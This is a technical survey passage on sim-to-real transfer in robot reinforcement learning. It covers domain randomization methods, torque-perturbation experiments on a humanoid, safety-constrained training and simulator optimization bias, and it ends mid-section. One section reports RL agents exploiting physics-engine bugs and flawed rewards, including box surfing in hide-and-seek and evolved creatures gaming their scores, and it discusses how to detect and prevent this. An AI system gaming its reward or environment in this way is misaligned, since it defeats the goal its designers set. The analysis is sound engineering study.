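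EPOpt, an existing remedy, trains only on the levels where the policy currently does worst. In the friction example where falls carry no penalty, maximizing the average over the worst half of the floors lowers the speed from 0.9 to 0.5 and cuts falls from 44 to 19 per cent. Using only the worst tenth lowers the speed to 0.2, the same as under the worst-case objective. EPOpt can therefore stop a policy from sacrificing performance on the hard levels, but it may make the policy too cautious. It also discards most of the experience it collects, which is a drawback if the policy had too little to begin with.

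Even telling the policy the true parameters may not be enough. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) gave them to a single policy for a simulated hopper and trained it uniformly over a wide range, but it still did worse than specialists trained separately for each setting. The single policy trained for about 12 million steps, three times as many as each specialist, but there were about a thousand specialists. Some of the settings were also impossible.

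### Telling the causes apart

In these cases, a policy can look overly conservative for three different reasons. Sometimes no policy could do better with the available information. Sometimes the recent past contains useful information, but the policy has no memory and can't use it. Sometimes a better policy of the same kind exists, but training has not found it.

An engineer can separate these causes in simulation by first giving the policy the true parameters and comparing it with specialists. If it still falls well short, as the hopper did, the problem is the training or the size of the network. If it does well, the problem was missing information, and the engineer can then remove the parameters and give the policy a memory instead. If performance holds up, the policy had lacked memory. If performance drops again and longer training doesn't help, the sensor history probably doesn't reveal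 the parameters in time, and some compromise is unavoidable.

An easier check is to compare the policy trained on the wide range with policies trained on a narrower range or without randomization. If one of these scores higher on average across the wide range, the policy trained there is not the best available. This check revealed the problem with the HalfCheetah policy.

The order of the levels can matter when training is the problem, but changing the order would not remove an unavoidable compromise. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which gradually widening the range gave better overall performance than training on a fixed target range from the start. They attribute the gain to a curriculum effect, in which the policy learns easier versions of the task first.

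### Letting the success rate set the width

Tiboni and colleagues automated gradual widening in a method called DORAEMON, which makes the training distribution as spread out as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough. It measures spread by entropy, which is log w for a uniform range of width w, so doubling the width always adds the same amount of entropy.

1. The engineer sets outer limits for each parameter, a rule for what counts as success, and a minimum success rate α.
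2. The policy trains for K episodes on levels drawn from the current distribution. The program records each level and whether the policy succeeded on it.
3. The program estimates how often the policy would succeed under a new distribution by reweighting those records. The estimate is (1/K) Σ [p_new(ξ) / p_old(ξ)] × s, where ξ is the level and s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A level twice as likely under the new distribution counts double.
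4. Among distributions close to the current one, the program picks the one with the highest entropy whose estimated success rate is at least α. The limit on closeness prevents a sudden jump in difficulty.
5. If the success rate has dropped below α, the program picks the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate instead, which can mean narrowing the range. Training then resumes at step 2.

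The reweighting in step 3 saves a good deal of computation because the program needs no extra episodes to determine how far to widen the range. The original version of an earlier automatic method used half its training time at the edges of the range. DORAEMON's policy also receives a fixed length of recent history, so it can adapt to the current level. Tiboni and colleagues report that it solved simulated tasks over a wider range of physics than rival methods. On a real seven-jointed arm, it pushed a box of unknown weight and centre of mass without further training.

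The method addresses the third problem, poor training on a range that is too hard too soon, and its history input helps with the second. It doesn't prevent timidity by itself, because the range grows based on a success rule that may ignore speed. Suppose success in the friction example means only that the robot stays up, and the penalty for a fall is 1.4 or more. The policy then settles at a speed of 0.2 and succeeds on every floor with friction from 0.1 to 0.9, so the range grows to its limits with no sign that the robot is moving slowly.

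A stricter rule brings back the other failure. Suppose success means staying up at a speed of 0.8, the range has to stay centred on 0.5, and α is 75 per cent. If the robot runs at 0.8, the range can grow to between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot then meets the constraint on average but falls on every floor below 0.4, which is a quarter of the range. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting results for separate groups of conditions as well as the overall average, which would at least reveal this failure.

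Because DORAEMON uses no data from the real machine, it also can't identify which part of the range matters. For their drawer task, Chebotar and colleagues instead kept the range narrow and moved it, using a few runs in the target setting to find simulator parameters that reproduced the arm's behaviour there. In simulation, they needed three rounds of this when the cabinet was 15 centimetres from its original position and five when it was 22 centimetres away. With a real arm, one round was enough to open the drawer in all 20 trials.

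Tiboni and colleagues' implementation of DORAEMON also draws each parameter independently, so a wide distribution can pair a heavy body with the inertia of a light one. Lee warns that a policy can learn the wrong lessons from implausible combinations, and advises keeping realistic links between the parameters.

DORAEMON also cannot fix a structural mismatch between the simulator and the real car. When Czechmanowski and colleagues left the lag in the racing car's steering and motor out of the simulation, the policy turned into corners too late, and its average lap time on the real track rose from 5.77 to 6.79 seconds.

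## A humanoid robot facing physics that no randomized parameter could express

Engineers can often add an effect they know a simulator lacks, such as the lag in the racing car's steering. Other differences between the simulator and reality are harder to fix because nobody has measured them or the simulator has no setting for them. For example, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real joints have internal springs, which most robot simulators leave out.

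In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Junhyeok Cha, Woohyun Cha and colleagues explain mathematically why randomizing parameters cannot reproduce every physical effect. They test an alternative on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears, which makes it hard to know how much torque reaches a joint.

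### Randomized parameters as an extra torque

Take a single joint that swivels a leg about a vertical axis, so that gravity has no effect on it. A simple simulator works out its motion from

I·a + c·v = u

where a is the joint's acceleration, v its speed, I its inertia, c its damping and u the motor torque. Suppose randomization changes the inertia by ΔI, the damping by Δc and the motor's strength by a fraction k. The simulator then solves

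(I + ΔI)·a + (c + Δc)·v = (1 + k)·u

Moving the changes to the right-hand side gives

I·a + c·v = u + [k·u − ΔI·a − Δc·v]

The left-hand side describes the original joint, and the bracket is an extra torque. Randomizing the three parameters is therefore equivalent to keeping them at their original values and adding this torque. The values of ΔI, Δc and k change every episode, but the extra torque is always a weighted sum of the motor torque, the acceleration and the speed.

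Suppose the real joint has a spring of stiffness K that pulls it towards an angle q₀. The spring adds a torque of −K(q − q₀), which depends on the joint's angle q, but no term in the bracket depends on q. If someone turns the real joint away from q₀ and lets go with the motor off, it swings back. The simulated joint stays where it is for every value of ΔI, Δc and k. Widening the ranges allows larger weights in the sum but doesn't add a term that depends on q.

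The same steps work for the whole robot, whose motion follows

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_motor

Here q is the list of joint angles, and the terms on the left stand for inertia, the effects of motion (such as centrifugal force), gravity and contact with the ground. Cha and colleagues split each term into its standard value and a deviation caused by the randomized parameters p. They collect the deviations into one extra torque, τ(x; p), which depends on the robot's state x. The simulator's equations fix the form of τ, and randomization only chooses p. If no value of p produces the torque of a real effect, that effect never occurs in training.

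Varying a limb's mass can imitate a weak spring, because gravity's pull at most joints depends on the angle. Suppose a 15-kilogram leg hangs with its centre of mass 0.4 metres below the hip. Changing its mass by 40 per cent changes gravity's pull by about 24 newton-metres per radian, roughly a tenth of the stiffness that Cha and colleagues later added to TOCABI's joints. The change in mass also alters the leg's inertia, which a spring wouldn't do.

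They give two reasons why the available torques are so limited. Engineers often can't change certain simulator parameters during training, such as the softness of contacts. The formulas for motors and gears are also often too simple to include effects such as hysteresis, where the response depends on the gear's earlier motion.

The engineer's choice of parameters matters too. Simulators can model joint springs. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the manual for the simulator in which the team ran the joint-spring test, lists stiffness among the ordinary joint settings. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) varies joint stiffness during training, and *SENSE-STEP* (2026) varies both joint stiffness and actuator hysteresis for a soft four-legged robot. An engineer who had known about the springs could probably have added them, but effects that nobody has thought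 of are a harder problem.

### Random networks instead of random parameters

Cha and colleagues replace the simulator's family of extra torques with a broader one, using small neural networks with random weights.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The weights stay the same until the episode ends, and nothing trains them.
2. At every step, the network receives the robot's simulated state, including its joint angles, speeds and foot contacts. It outputs a torque for each joint and a force on the body.
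3. The simulator adds these to the policy's own torques, up to a limit of 50 newton-metres per joint and 80 newtons on the body.
4. Only half of the 4,096 simulated robots receive the extra torques. The researchers found this necessary for the policy to learn a proper gait.

The method needs no data from the real robot. Other groups use recordings to learn a correction, as *Isaac Sim-to-Real* did for the motors of a Unitree Go1. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) learns a model of the whole robot's dynamics to handle payloads and hardware wear outside the randomized range.

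An older alternative, random force injection, also adds torques but draws them regardless of the robot's state. *HiLo* draws a new torque for each joint at every simulation step, along with an offset that stays fixed for the episode. Cha and colleagues tested a version that replaced the offset with a random change in motor strength.

Purely random torques partly cancel out. If a joint receives a torque between −50 and 50 newton-metres, redrawn 125 times a second, the average over half a second is typically about 4 newton-metres. A spring, by contrast, pushes the same way every time the leg passes through the same position, and so does a network with fixed weights. The policy therefore has to learn to walk against a consistent disturbance.

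All three methods gave the policy a memory of recent observations. During training, another network used this memory to reconstruct information hidden from the policy. In the new method, that information included the added torques, so the policy got practice at estimating the disturbance acting on it. This may account for some of the method's advantage, but the researchers did not test it separately.

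The new family also has gaps. The network has no constant terms, so it adds nothing when its inputs are all zero. The researchers chose this because they assumed the simulator is most accurate when the robot is motionless in its default pose. Like the *HiLo* team, they randomized the control delay separately, by up to 10 milliseconds.

They hypothesize that the networks work better because they cover more of the possible gaps between simulation and reality. This can't be the whole explanation, because although a suitable network could approximate a separate spring at each joint, random weights will almost never produce one. More likely, training against many consistent disturbances prepares a policy for others it was not trained on.

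### Springs, soft ground and a gym mat

The researchers trained all the policies in Isaac Gym for the same number of updates. For the domain-randomized policies, they varied ground friction, the robot's masses, the inertia and damping of its joints, motor strength and the control delay, and they added pushes and sensor noise. Apart from the added torques, the new method varied only the delay.

They then moved the policies to MuJoCo and commanded a forward speed of 0.8 metres per second. In one test they added a spring with a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian to every joint, to pull the joint towards its starting angle. The table gives the average speeds in metres per second.

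| Condition | Domain randomization | Random force injection | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the randomized range | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Added joint springs | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three domain-randomized policies collapsed and the third made no progress. But these policies had also done badly without springs, reaching only about half the commanded speed with normal joints and about a fifth with damping and friction at the top of the range used in training. Policies this weak might have failed with springs even if they had trained with them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the missing physics.

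The comparison with random force injection is more informative because the two methods started at similar speeds. With the springs, the random-network policies kept 43 per cent of their normal speed, while the force-injection policies kept 8 per cent. This supports the idea that the added torques should depend on the robot's state.

The robot trained with the new method still lost more than half its speed. One reason may be that the networks could add at most 50 newton-metres of torque in training. The spring exerts that much on a joint only 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from its starting angle, and a walking leg usually bends further than that.

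The springs are also only a rough model of a flexible joint. A real robot's joint usually flexes between the motor and the limb, so the two can move separately. The test spring instead pulls the whole joint back to one pose, like a rubber band around the knee.

Another test combined softer ground, rough terrain and feet of a different shape and mass. All three domain-randomized policies fell within 6 seconds. Of the three random-force-injection policies, one fell at 12 seconds, another fell at 52, and the third lasted the full minute. All three random-network policies stayed up, averaging 0.47 metres per second. The three changes were made together, so the test doesn't show which of them caused the falls.

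In the largest test, 2,048 simulated robots walked in Isaac Gym for 20 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.4 metres per second. The researchers first used the ranges from domain-randomized training, then widened them by 10 per cent.

| Method | Success in the training ranges | Success in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% |
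| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% |

This test provides little evidence about physics outside the parameter family, because it only widens the ranges of parameters that domain randomization already varies. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the friction range, so it is unclear how new the wider conditions were. More surprisingly, the domain-randomization policies failed 120 times within the ranges they were trained on, while the random-network policies failed only 6 times. As with the HalfCheetah, a better policy for the range existed, but randomized training had not found it.

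Random force injection did worst here, which is puzzling because it had clearly beaten domain randomization in MuJoCo. Cha and colleagues suspect that applying forces to only half of the robots during training left the policy poorly suited to a test without those forces. But they trained the random-network policies with the same split, and those did best.

On the real TOCABI, all three methods worked in the laboratory without further training, even though the floor was uneven and slippery. Their tracking errors were similar, though the random-network policies followed forward and sideways commands slightly better and the domain-randomized policies followed turning commands best.

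The researchers then had the robot walk at 0.4 metres per second over a gym mat measuring 150 by 200 centimetres and 6 centimetres thick. All the domain-randomized policies fell. Some policies trained with random force injection crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly off course. All the random-network policies crossed it. The robot also carried extra batteries on its body and 3 kilograms on each foot during these runs, so the softness of the mat was not the only change. The crossing was also short, since the robot covers two metres in five seconds at the commanded speed.

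### Does the real effect have to be in the family?

The 2025 version of the paper states that domain randomization will succeed if it can produce the torque that corresponds to the real gap. The 2026 version states that it will succeed only if it can do this. Neither claim holds in general. Hamed and colleagues found that including the test conditions in a broad range often didn't help, and the Laikago walked without any randomized physics. TOCABI's laboratory runs are also evidence against the 2026 claim, because the domain-randomized policies transferred even though the robot's gears almost certainly have effects that the simulator's simple motor model leaves out.

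The derivation shows only that training will not contain certain disturbances, however wide the parameter ranges are. Only experiments can show whether a policy can tolerate a disturbance that was absent from its training. The random-network policies tolerated the springs to some extent, although their training almost certainly never included them.

Cha and colleagues compared different widths of domain randomization. The narrow setting varied the masses of the robot's parts by 20 per cent either way and the delay by up to 5 milliseconds. The wide setting raised these limits to 60 per cent and 15 milliseconds, and the reference setting, used in the main experiments, lay in between. The error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second for the reference setting, 0.27 for the wide one and 0.35 for the narrow one.

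They attribute the poorer performance with very wide ranges to overly cautious policies, but caution cannot explain why the narrow range did worst. Perhaps the policies needed some breadth just to transfer from one simulator to another, although chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. The researchers don't report how the wide-range policies handled the springs, so the experiments don't directly show that widening the range fails there.

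These errors are also hard to reconcile with the speeds in the spring test. The same method averaged 0.42 metres per second in that test, 0.38 below the command, but its typical error in the other experiment was 0.20. The two experiments may have measured different periods or different runs, so it is safer not to combine their figures.

The new method's designers also set up the methods they compared it with, and most of the comparisons use three training runs per method. The 2025 version, which used a different training procedure, also reports an advantage, but it comes from the same group and describes its network as "a mere example" of the idea.

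If the results hold up, they are evidence against varying only the parameters that a simulator offers, not against varied training in general. The new method is itself a form of varied training, with a different disturbance in every episode.

### Safety limits and missing tyre forces

The gap between simulation and reality can also matter when a robot appears to be doing its job. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that have to keep a running cost, such as a penalty for collisions, within a fixed limit. Domain randomization trains the policy to maximize its average reward over the randomized simulators while keeping its average cost within the limit. Going close to the limit often brings more reward, so even a small error in the simulators can push the policy over it.

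They illustrate this with a choice between two actions. In every simulator, the bolder action might lead to a state that earns reward but counts towards the limit 60 per cent of the time, and the safer one 50 per cent of the time, while the real chances are 70 and 60 per cent. If the limit allows a 60 per cent chance, training selects the bolder action, which breaks the limit in reality. Averaging over more simulators doesn't help because they all have the same error.

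As and colleagues then tested domain randomization on six simulated tasks, and it broke the safety limit in all of them. Five of the tests varied parameters that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso or a swinging pole. The simulator could represent these parameters, so engineers who had thought of them could have randomized them. In the sixth task, by contrast, a car learned to drive in a simulator without tyre forces, then drove in one that included them and a more detailed motor.

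The researchers also ran a kind of test on the car that the TOCABI study lacks. They widened the range of a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke the safety limit. This is more direct evidence that widening a range may not make up for missing physics, although they varied only one parameter.

To address this, they penalize actions whose predicted outcomes differ across the randomized simulators. At each step, the program simulates the same action under several sets of parameters and adds a multiple of the variance in the predicted next states to the cost function. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily on the unknown parameters.

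With the penalty, the policies stayed within the limit on all six simulated tasks and on two real machines, a remote-controlled car and a Unitree Go1. On the Go1, the limit applied to how often any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the limit on both machines, even though they had met it in simulation. The penalty also slowed the real car, which improved its performance because the domain-randomized policy often overshot the target.

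Setting the limit to zero during training lowered the car's real costs, but they still exceeded the original limit because training failed to find a policy that met the zero limit.

However, the penalty can't detect an error that all the simulators share. In the swivel-joint example, every randomized simulator predicts that a stationary joint will stay still when the motor is off, so the penalty is zero, even though a real joint with a spring would move. The mathematical guarantee in *SPiDR* therefore assumes that reality is close to the randomized simulators. The method probably worked for the car because fast, sharp driving makes the simulators disagree and also makes tyre forces matter more.

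The engineer also has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight on the real robot, then lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. A large enough initial weight can therefore make the first run safe without any real data, but finding one that doesn't slow the robot unnecessarily takes more runs on it.

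## Agents that exploit simulator errors shared by every training level

An error that all the training simulators share can leave a policy unprepared for real physics, as TOCABI's falls on the gym mat suggest. It can also give an agent an easy way to earn reward, so training favours behaviour that works only in the simulator.

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, and three to nine boxes that the agents could drag or lock in place. At each moment, hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of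 the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

The walls, rooms, team sizes, box shapes and starting positions changed from game to game, but the MuJoCo physics engine and the rules for moving and grabbing stayed the same.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelters, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Although the researchers expected no further strategies, after 380 million games the seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box beside it, grabbing the box and riding it to the shelter.

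In the game, agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were off the ground, and nothing received the opposite push. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold it and move both itself and the box. A real person can't move a crate steadily across the floor by walking on top of it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as it pushes them forwards. The agents' method worked for every layout, team size and number of boxes.

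Packt, a technology publisher, lists other tricks that OpenAI reported. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI says agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Variety seems to have helped the seekers discover box surfing. When Baker and colleagues kept the random walls, the agents went through all six stages of strategy, ending with box surfing and a defence in which hiders locked every box. Without walls, they reached only two or four stages, so they never got to box surfing, which is the fifth. This makes sense because seekers have little reason to surf until hiders can build shelters and lock the ramps away. Longer training might have produced surfing in the simpler games too. The experiment doesn't show whether varying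 the movement rule would have prevented it.

### Free energy for simulated creatures

Similar exploits appeared decades earlier in digital evolution, where a program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring designs with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers, some of which moved impossibly fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps as if speeds and forces stayed constant during each step.

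A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy can come from. Its energy should stay constant, but each step of Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the natural frequency in radians per second and h is the time step. With a step of 0.01 seconds and a frequency of 1, the energy grows by about 1 per cent in a second. At a frequency of 20, it grows about fiftyfold. The factor is greater than 1 for every mass and stiffness, so randomizing those values would change the size of the error but never turn the gain into a loss.

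In a later experiment on soft robots, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those cells back out, and the repeated pushes sent the creatures vibrating across the ground.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the stories don't show how common such exploits are. Neither experiment used domain randomization.

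### Wrong physics or a badly written reward

Some of the creatures earned high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than an error in the physics. Sims scored his land creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, and some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over, as a real tower would. Sims fixed this by giving the creatures time to settle before he measured their speed.

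Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping by scoring creatures on how high they lifted the block that had started lowest. Some creatures became long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air and earned nearly ten times the usual score.

An engineer can tell a fault in the physics from a fault in the reward by asking whether the behaviour would earn the same reward in reality. If it would, the reward needs rewriting, and a more accurate simulator won't help. Box surfing exploited a fault in the physics, since the seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders, as intended. The hiders on Packt's list that ran away endlessly with a box exploited a fault in the reward, which did not penalize leaving the play area. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the physics and the reward are both correct, like the robot that walked north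 instead of to its charging dock.

### Which exploits randomization removes

Suppose the walking robot trains on floors with friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, all equally likely, and the real floor has a coefficient of 0.53. The robot can walk normally. It can also vibrate its feet so that it slides forwards, but this works only when the friction is exactly 0.5. Finally, it can press a foot into the floor so that the contact solver, the part of the engine that keeps objects from passing through each other, throws the robot forwards. The returns in this table are invented.

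| Behaviour | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.6 | Average | Real floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Vibrating the feet | 0 | 120 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Exploiting the contact solver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the robot trains only at a friction of 0.5, vibrating its feet gives the highest return. Randomizing the friction lowers the average return from vibration to 40, well below that of normal walking. But the solver trick still returns 100 on every floor, so the robot learns the trick instead and still doesn't move forward on the real floor.

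Whether randomization removes an exploit depends on what the engineer varies. An exploit that needs a particular time step would lose its advantage if training varied the time step. But engineers usually fix the time step, the contact solver, and the rules that end an episode.

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise survived about as often in simulation as the other policies, but on the real bicycle it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The policy may have been exploiting a simulator error, a behaviour that randomization removed in the other policies, or it may have been fragile.

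*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that some simulator errors persist when a parameter changes. In its simulations, robot arms put objects into containers. The PhysX engine sometimes calculated that a can overlapped the wall of a basket, by a median of 21.5 millimetres, when the two were not touching. It then removed the supposed overlap in a single step of 4 milliseconds. At the median overlap, this requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, so the can flew out of the basket.

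They then placed the can in the basket, without a robot, at 300 positions close to one where this had happened. PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent when they made the can ten times heavier. Randomizing the mass over that range would therefore hardly affect how often the error occurs. In these tasks the error hurts the policies, because it undoes correct placements, but a policy rewarded for throwing could benefit from it.

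### Why scores on sampled simulators are too high

Randomized training can also overestimate a policy's performance because it uses a limited sample of simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with network weights θ in a simulator with parameters ξ. Its average over n sampled simulators is

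Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

and the bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where both maxima run over all policies θ. The first term is the score that the best policy for the sample gets on that sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the highest average return that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The first can't be lower, because it allows a different policy for each sample, chosen to suit the simulators that happen to be in it.

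The expected bias cannot grow as n, the number of simulators, increases. Averaging a policy's return over n + 1 simulators gives the same result as leaving out each simulator in turn, averaging over the remaining n, and then averaging those n + 1 results. A single policy used for all these smaller sets can't score higher on average than separate policies chosen for each set.

Suppose the robot can walk or vibrate its feet but can't exploit the contact solver. The best true average is 70. If training samples one floor, its friction has a one-in-three chance of being 0.5, where vibrating scores 120. Otherwise, the best score is 70. The expected best score is therefore (1/3) × 120 + (2/3) × 70, or 86.7.

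| Floors sampled | Expected best score | Excess over the true best average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 70.4 | 0.4 |

### When to stop adding simulators

Muratore and colleagues used this idea to decide when a policy has trained on enough simulators. They can't calculate the bias directly, so their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible policy's.

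1. The program draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws several new sets. For each one, it starts from the candidate and trains a reference policy on that set.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference in the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference in return estimates how much the candidate could improve.
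4. If a reference does worse than the candidate in some simulator, the program looks for another reference that does better there. If it finds none, it counts the difference as zero.
5. The program repeatedly resamples these differences to estimate an upper confidence limit on their average. It stops if the limit is no higher than a threshold β, and otherwise starts again with more simulators.

If a candidate passes, its average return over the distribution should be within β of the best possible, at roughly the chosen confidence level. This depends on the references being good. Randomized training missed a better policy for the HalfCheetah, and if training the references also misses one, the estimated shortfall will be too small. SPOTA also takes a lot of computation, because much of the simulation is used to train references that won't be deployed.

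Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with standard settings solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole.

SPOTA's policies usually worked on both machines without further training, but so did policies trained with EPOpt, which focuses on the levels where the policy performs worst and lacks SPOTA's stopping test. The results therefore support randomization more than the stopping test. All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear.

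### Errors that do not average out

The bias shrinks because a larger sample represents the simulator's distribution more accurately, but the distribution may still be wrong about reality. Suppose the simulator adds an error e(θ) to the return of policy θ on every level. The average over n levels is then

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J_true(θ, ξᵢ) + e(θ)

where J_true is the return without the error. Increasing n makes the first term more accurate and leaves e(θ) unchanged.

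If the robot in the example can also exploit the contact solver, its expected best score falls from 106.7 with one sampled floor to 102.2 with two and 100.0 with ten. The best true average in the simulator is 100, so the simulation optimization bias has practically disappeared with ten floors, but the robot still earns nothing on the real floor.

SPOTA would not detect this exploit. Its reference policies train in the same flawed simulator, so they would learn the same exploit and would not outperform the candidate. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the sampled distribution covers the target system, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine.

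### Testing in a second engine

Testing a policy in a second physics engine (a sim-to-sim test) can reveal that it relies on the first engine's errors. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the can test in MuJoCo with its default settings, the can flew out in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent in PhysX. MuJoCo removes an overlap over several steps. When the researchers made it remove overlaps faster, the share rose to 42 per cent, so the result depends on the engine's settings as well as the choice of engine.

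In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), engineers trained a policy in Isaac Gym and tested it in a second simulator that models soil more accurately. The policy succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time both in the second simulator and on a real excavator. A version trained without the main randomization succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

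A poor result in the second engine is harder to interpret, because the policy may have relied on an exploit or may be sensitive to ordinary differences between the engines. TOCABI's domain-randomized policies reached only about half the commanded speed in MuJoCo, but they walked on the real robot in the laboratory. A good result doesn't rule out an exploit either, because both engines may have the same flaw.

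Engineers can also train in several engines at once. *PolySim* (2025) points out that randomizing parameters in one engine leaves its contact solver, time-stepping method and motor model unchanged. Lei, Zhou and colleagues trained humanoid policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis simultaneously, then tested them in MuJoCo. The policies had a 52.8 per cent higher success rate at following recorded motions than policies trained in Isaac Sim alone. The policies trained in all three engines also ran on a real Unitree G1 without further training.

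The paper claims to prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. But its argument assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every individual simulator, and it applies only to the best mixture, which engineers can't identify without knowing the real dynamics. If all the simulators share an error, mixing them won't remove it.

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, so the three simulators are not fully independent. In the example, if the solver trick scored 100 in two of three equally weighted simulators and 0 in the third, it would average 67, just below the 70 for normal walking. A trick that scored slightly higher in those two simulators would beat normal walking.

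### Plausibility checks, penalties and repairs

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that checks the physics at every time step. It looks for objects whose speed jumps just after a contact, then discards cases that gravity or a push from the robot could explain. It can also replay an episode exactly except for one changed setting, to test whether the suspected error caused the failure.

The tool detects sudden motion, so it would probably miss box surfing. A surfing agent holds the box and moves at the same speed as the box, which looks like an ordinary push. A check for box surfing would have to identify where the agent's own force comes from, so engineers need some idea of what kind of error to look for.

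Penalties on motor torque or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reduce the reward from some exploits. In the example, a penalty of more than 30 points on the solver trick would make normal walking score higher, as long as walking did not incur the penalty too. Such penalties might have removed the advantage of Sims's twitching swimmers, but box surfing needs no violent movement.

Such penalties may also have little effect. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, reports that its method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5 per cent in one run but by only 7.2 per cent in a three-run replication. In a different simulator, making the smoothness term 50 or 60 times stronger changed joint acceleration by about 1 per cent. None of these reductions was statistically significant.

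A penalty also works only if the simulator measures the force correctly. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control system for braking aircraft on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Lehman and colleagues recount that some solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store. The numbers rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded the landings as perfectly gentle.

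Correcting the engine removes the error, but a crude correction can cause new failures. Zhou and colleagues first limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects. In new trials with this limit, a robot-control model called LingBot-VA put the can in the basket 90 per cent of the time, up from 74. But its success rate at putting other objects in a basket fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent, presumably because the limit also interfered with contacts that the task needed.

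They then traced the false contacts to a threshold that made PhysX mishandle very small triangles in the basket's thin wall. Lowering the threshold eliminated the ejections in new trials, and LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89.

Fixing one simulator error may leave others. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They corrected the model, but the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

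## Measuring the system or widening the range: a pendulum experiment and the wider dispute

Correcting a simulator usually requires measurements on the real machine, which take time and can damage it. Widening a randomized range requires only computation. Engineers who can do a few real runs have to decide how much to trust their measurements and how much randomization to add.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, experimented on a simulated pendulum and found that measuring the system mattered far more than widening the range. Other researchers have reported results that seem to show the opposite, although several worked on systems their simulators could not reproduce.

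### A pendulum with a hidden mass and length

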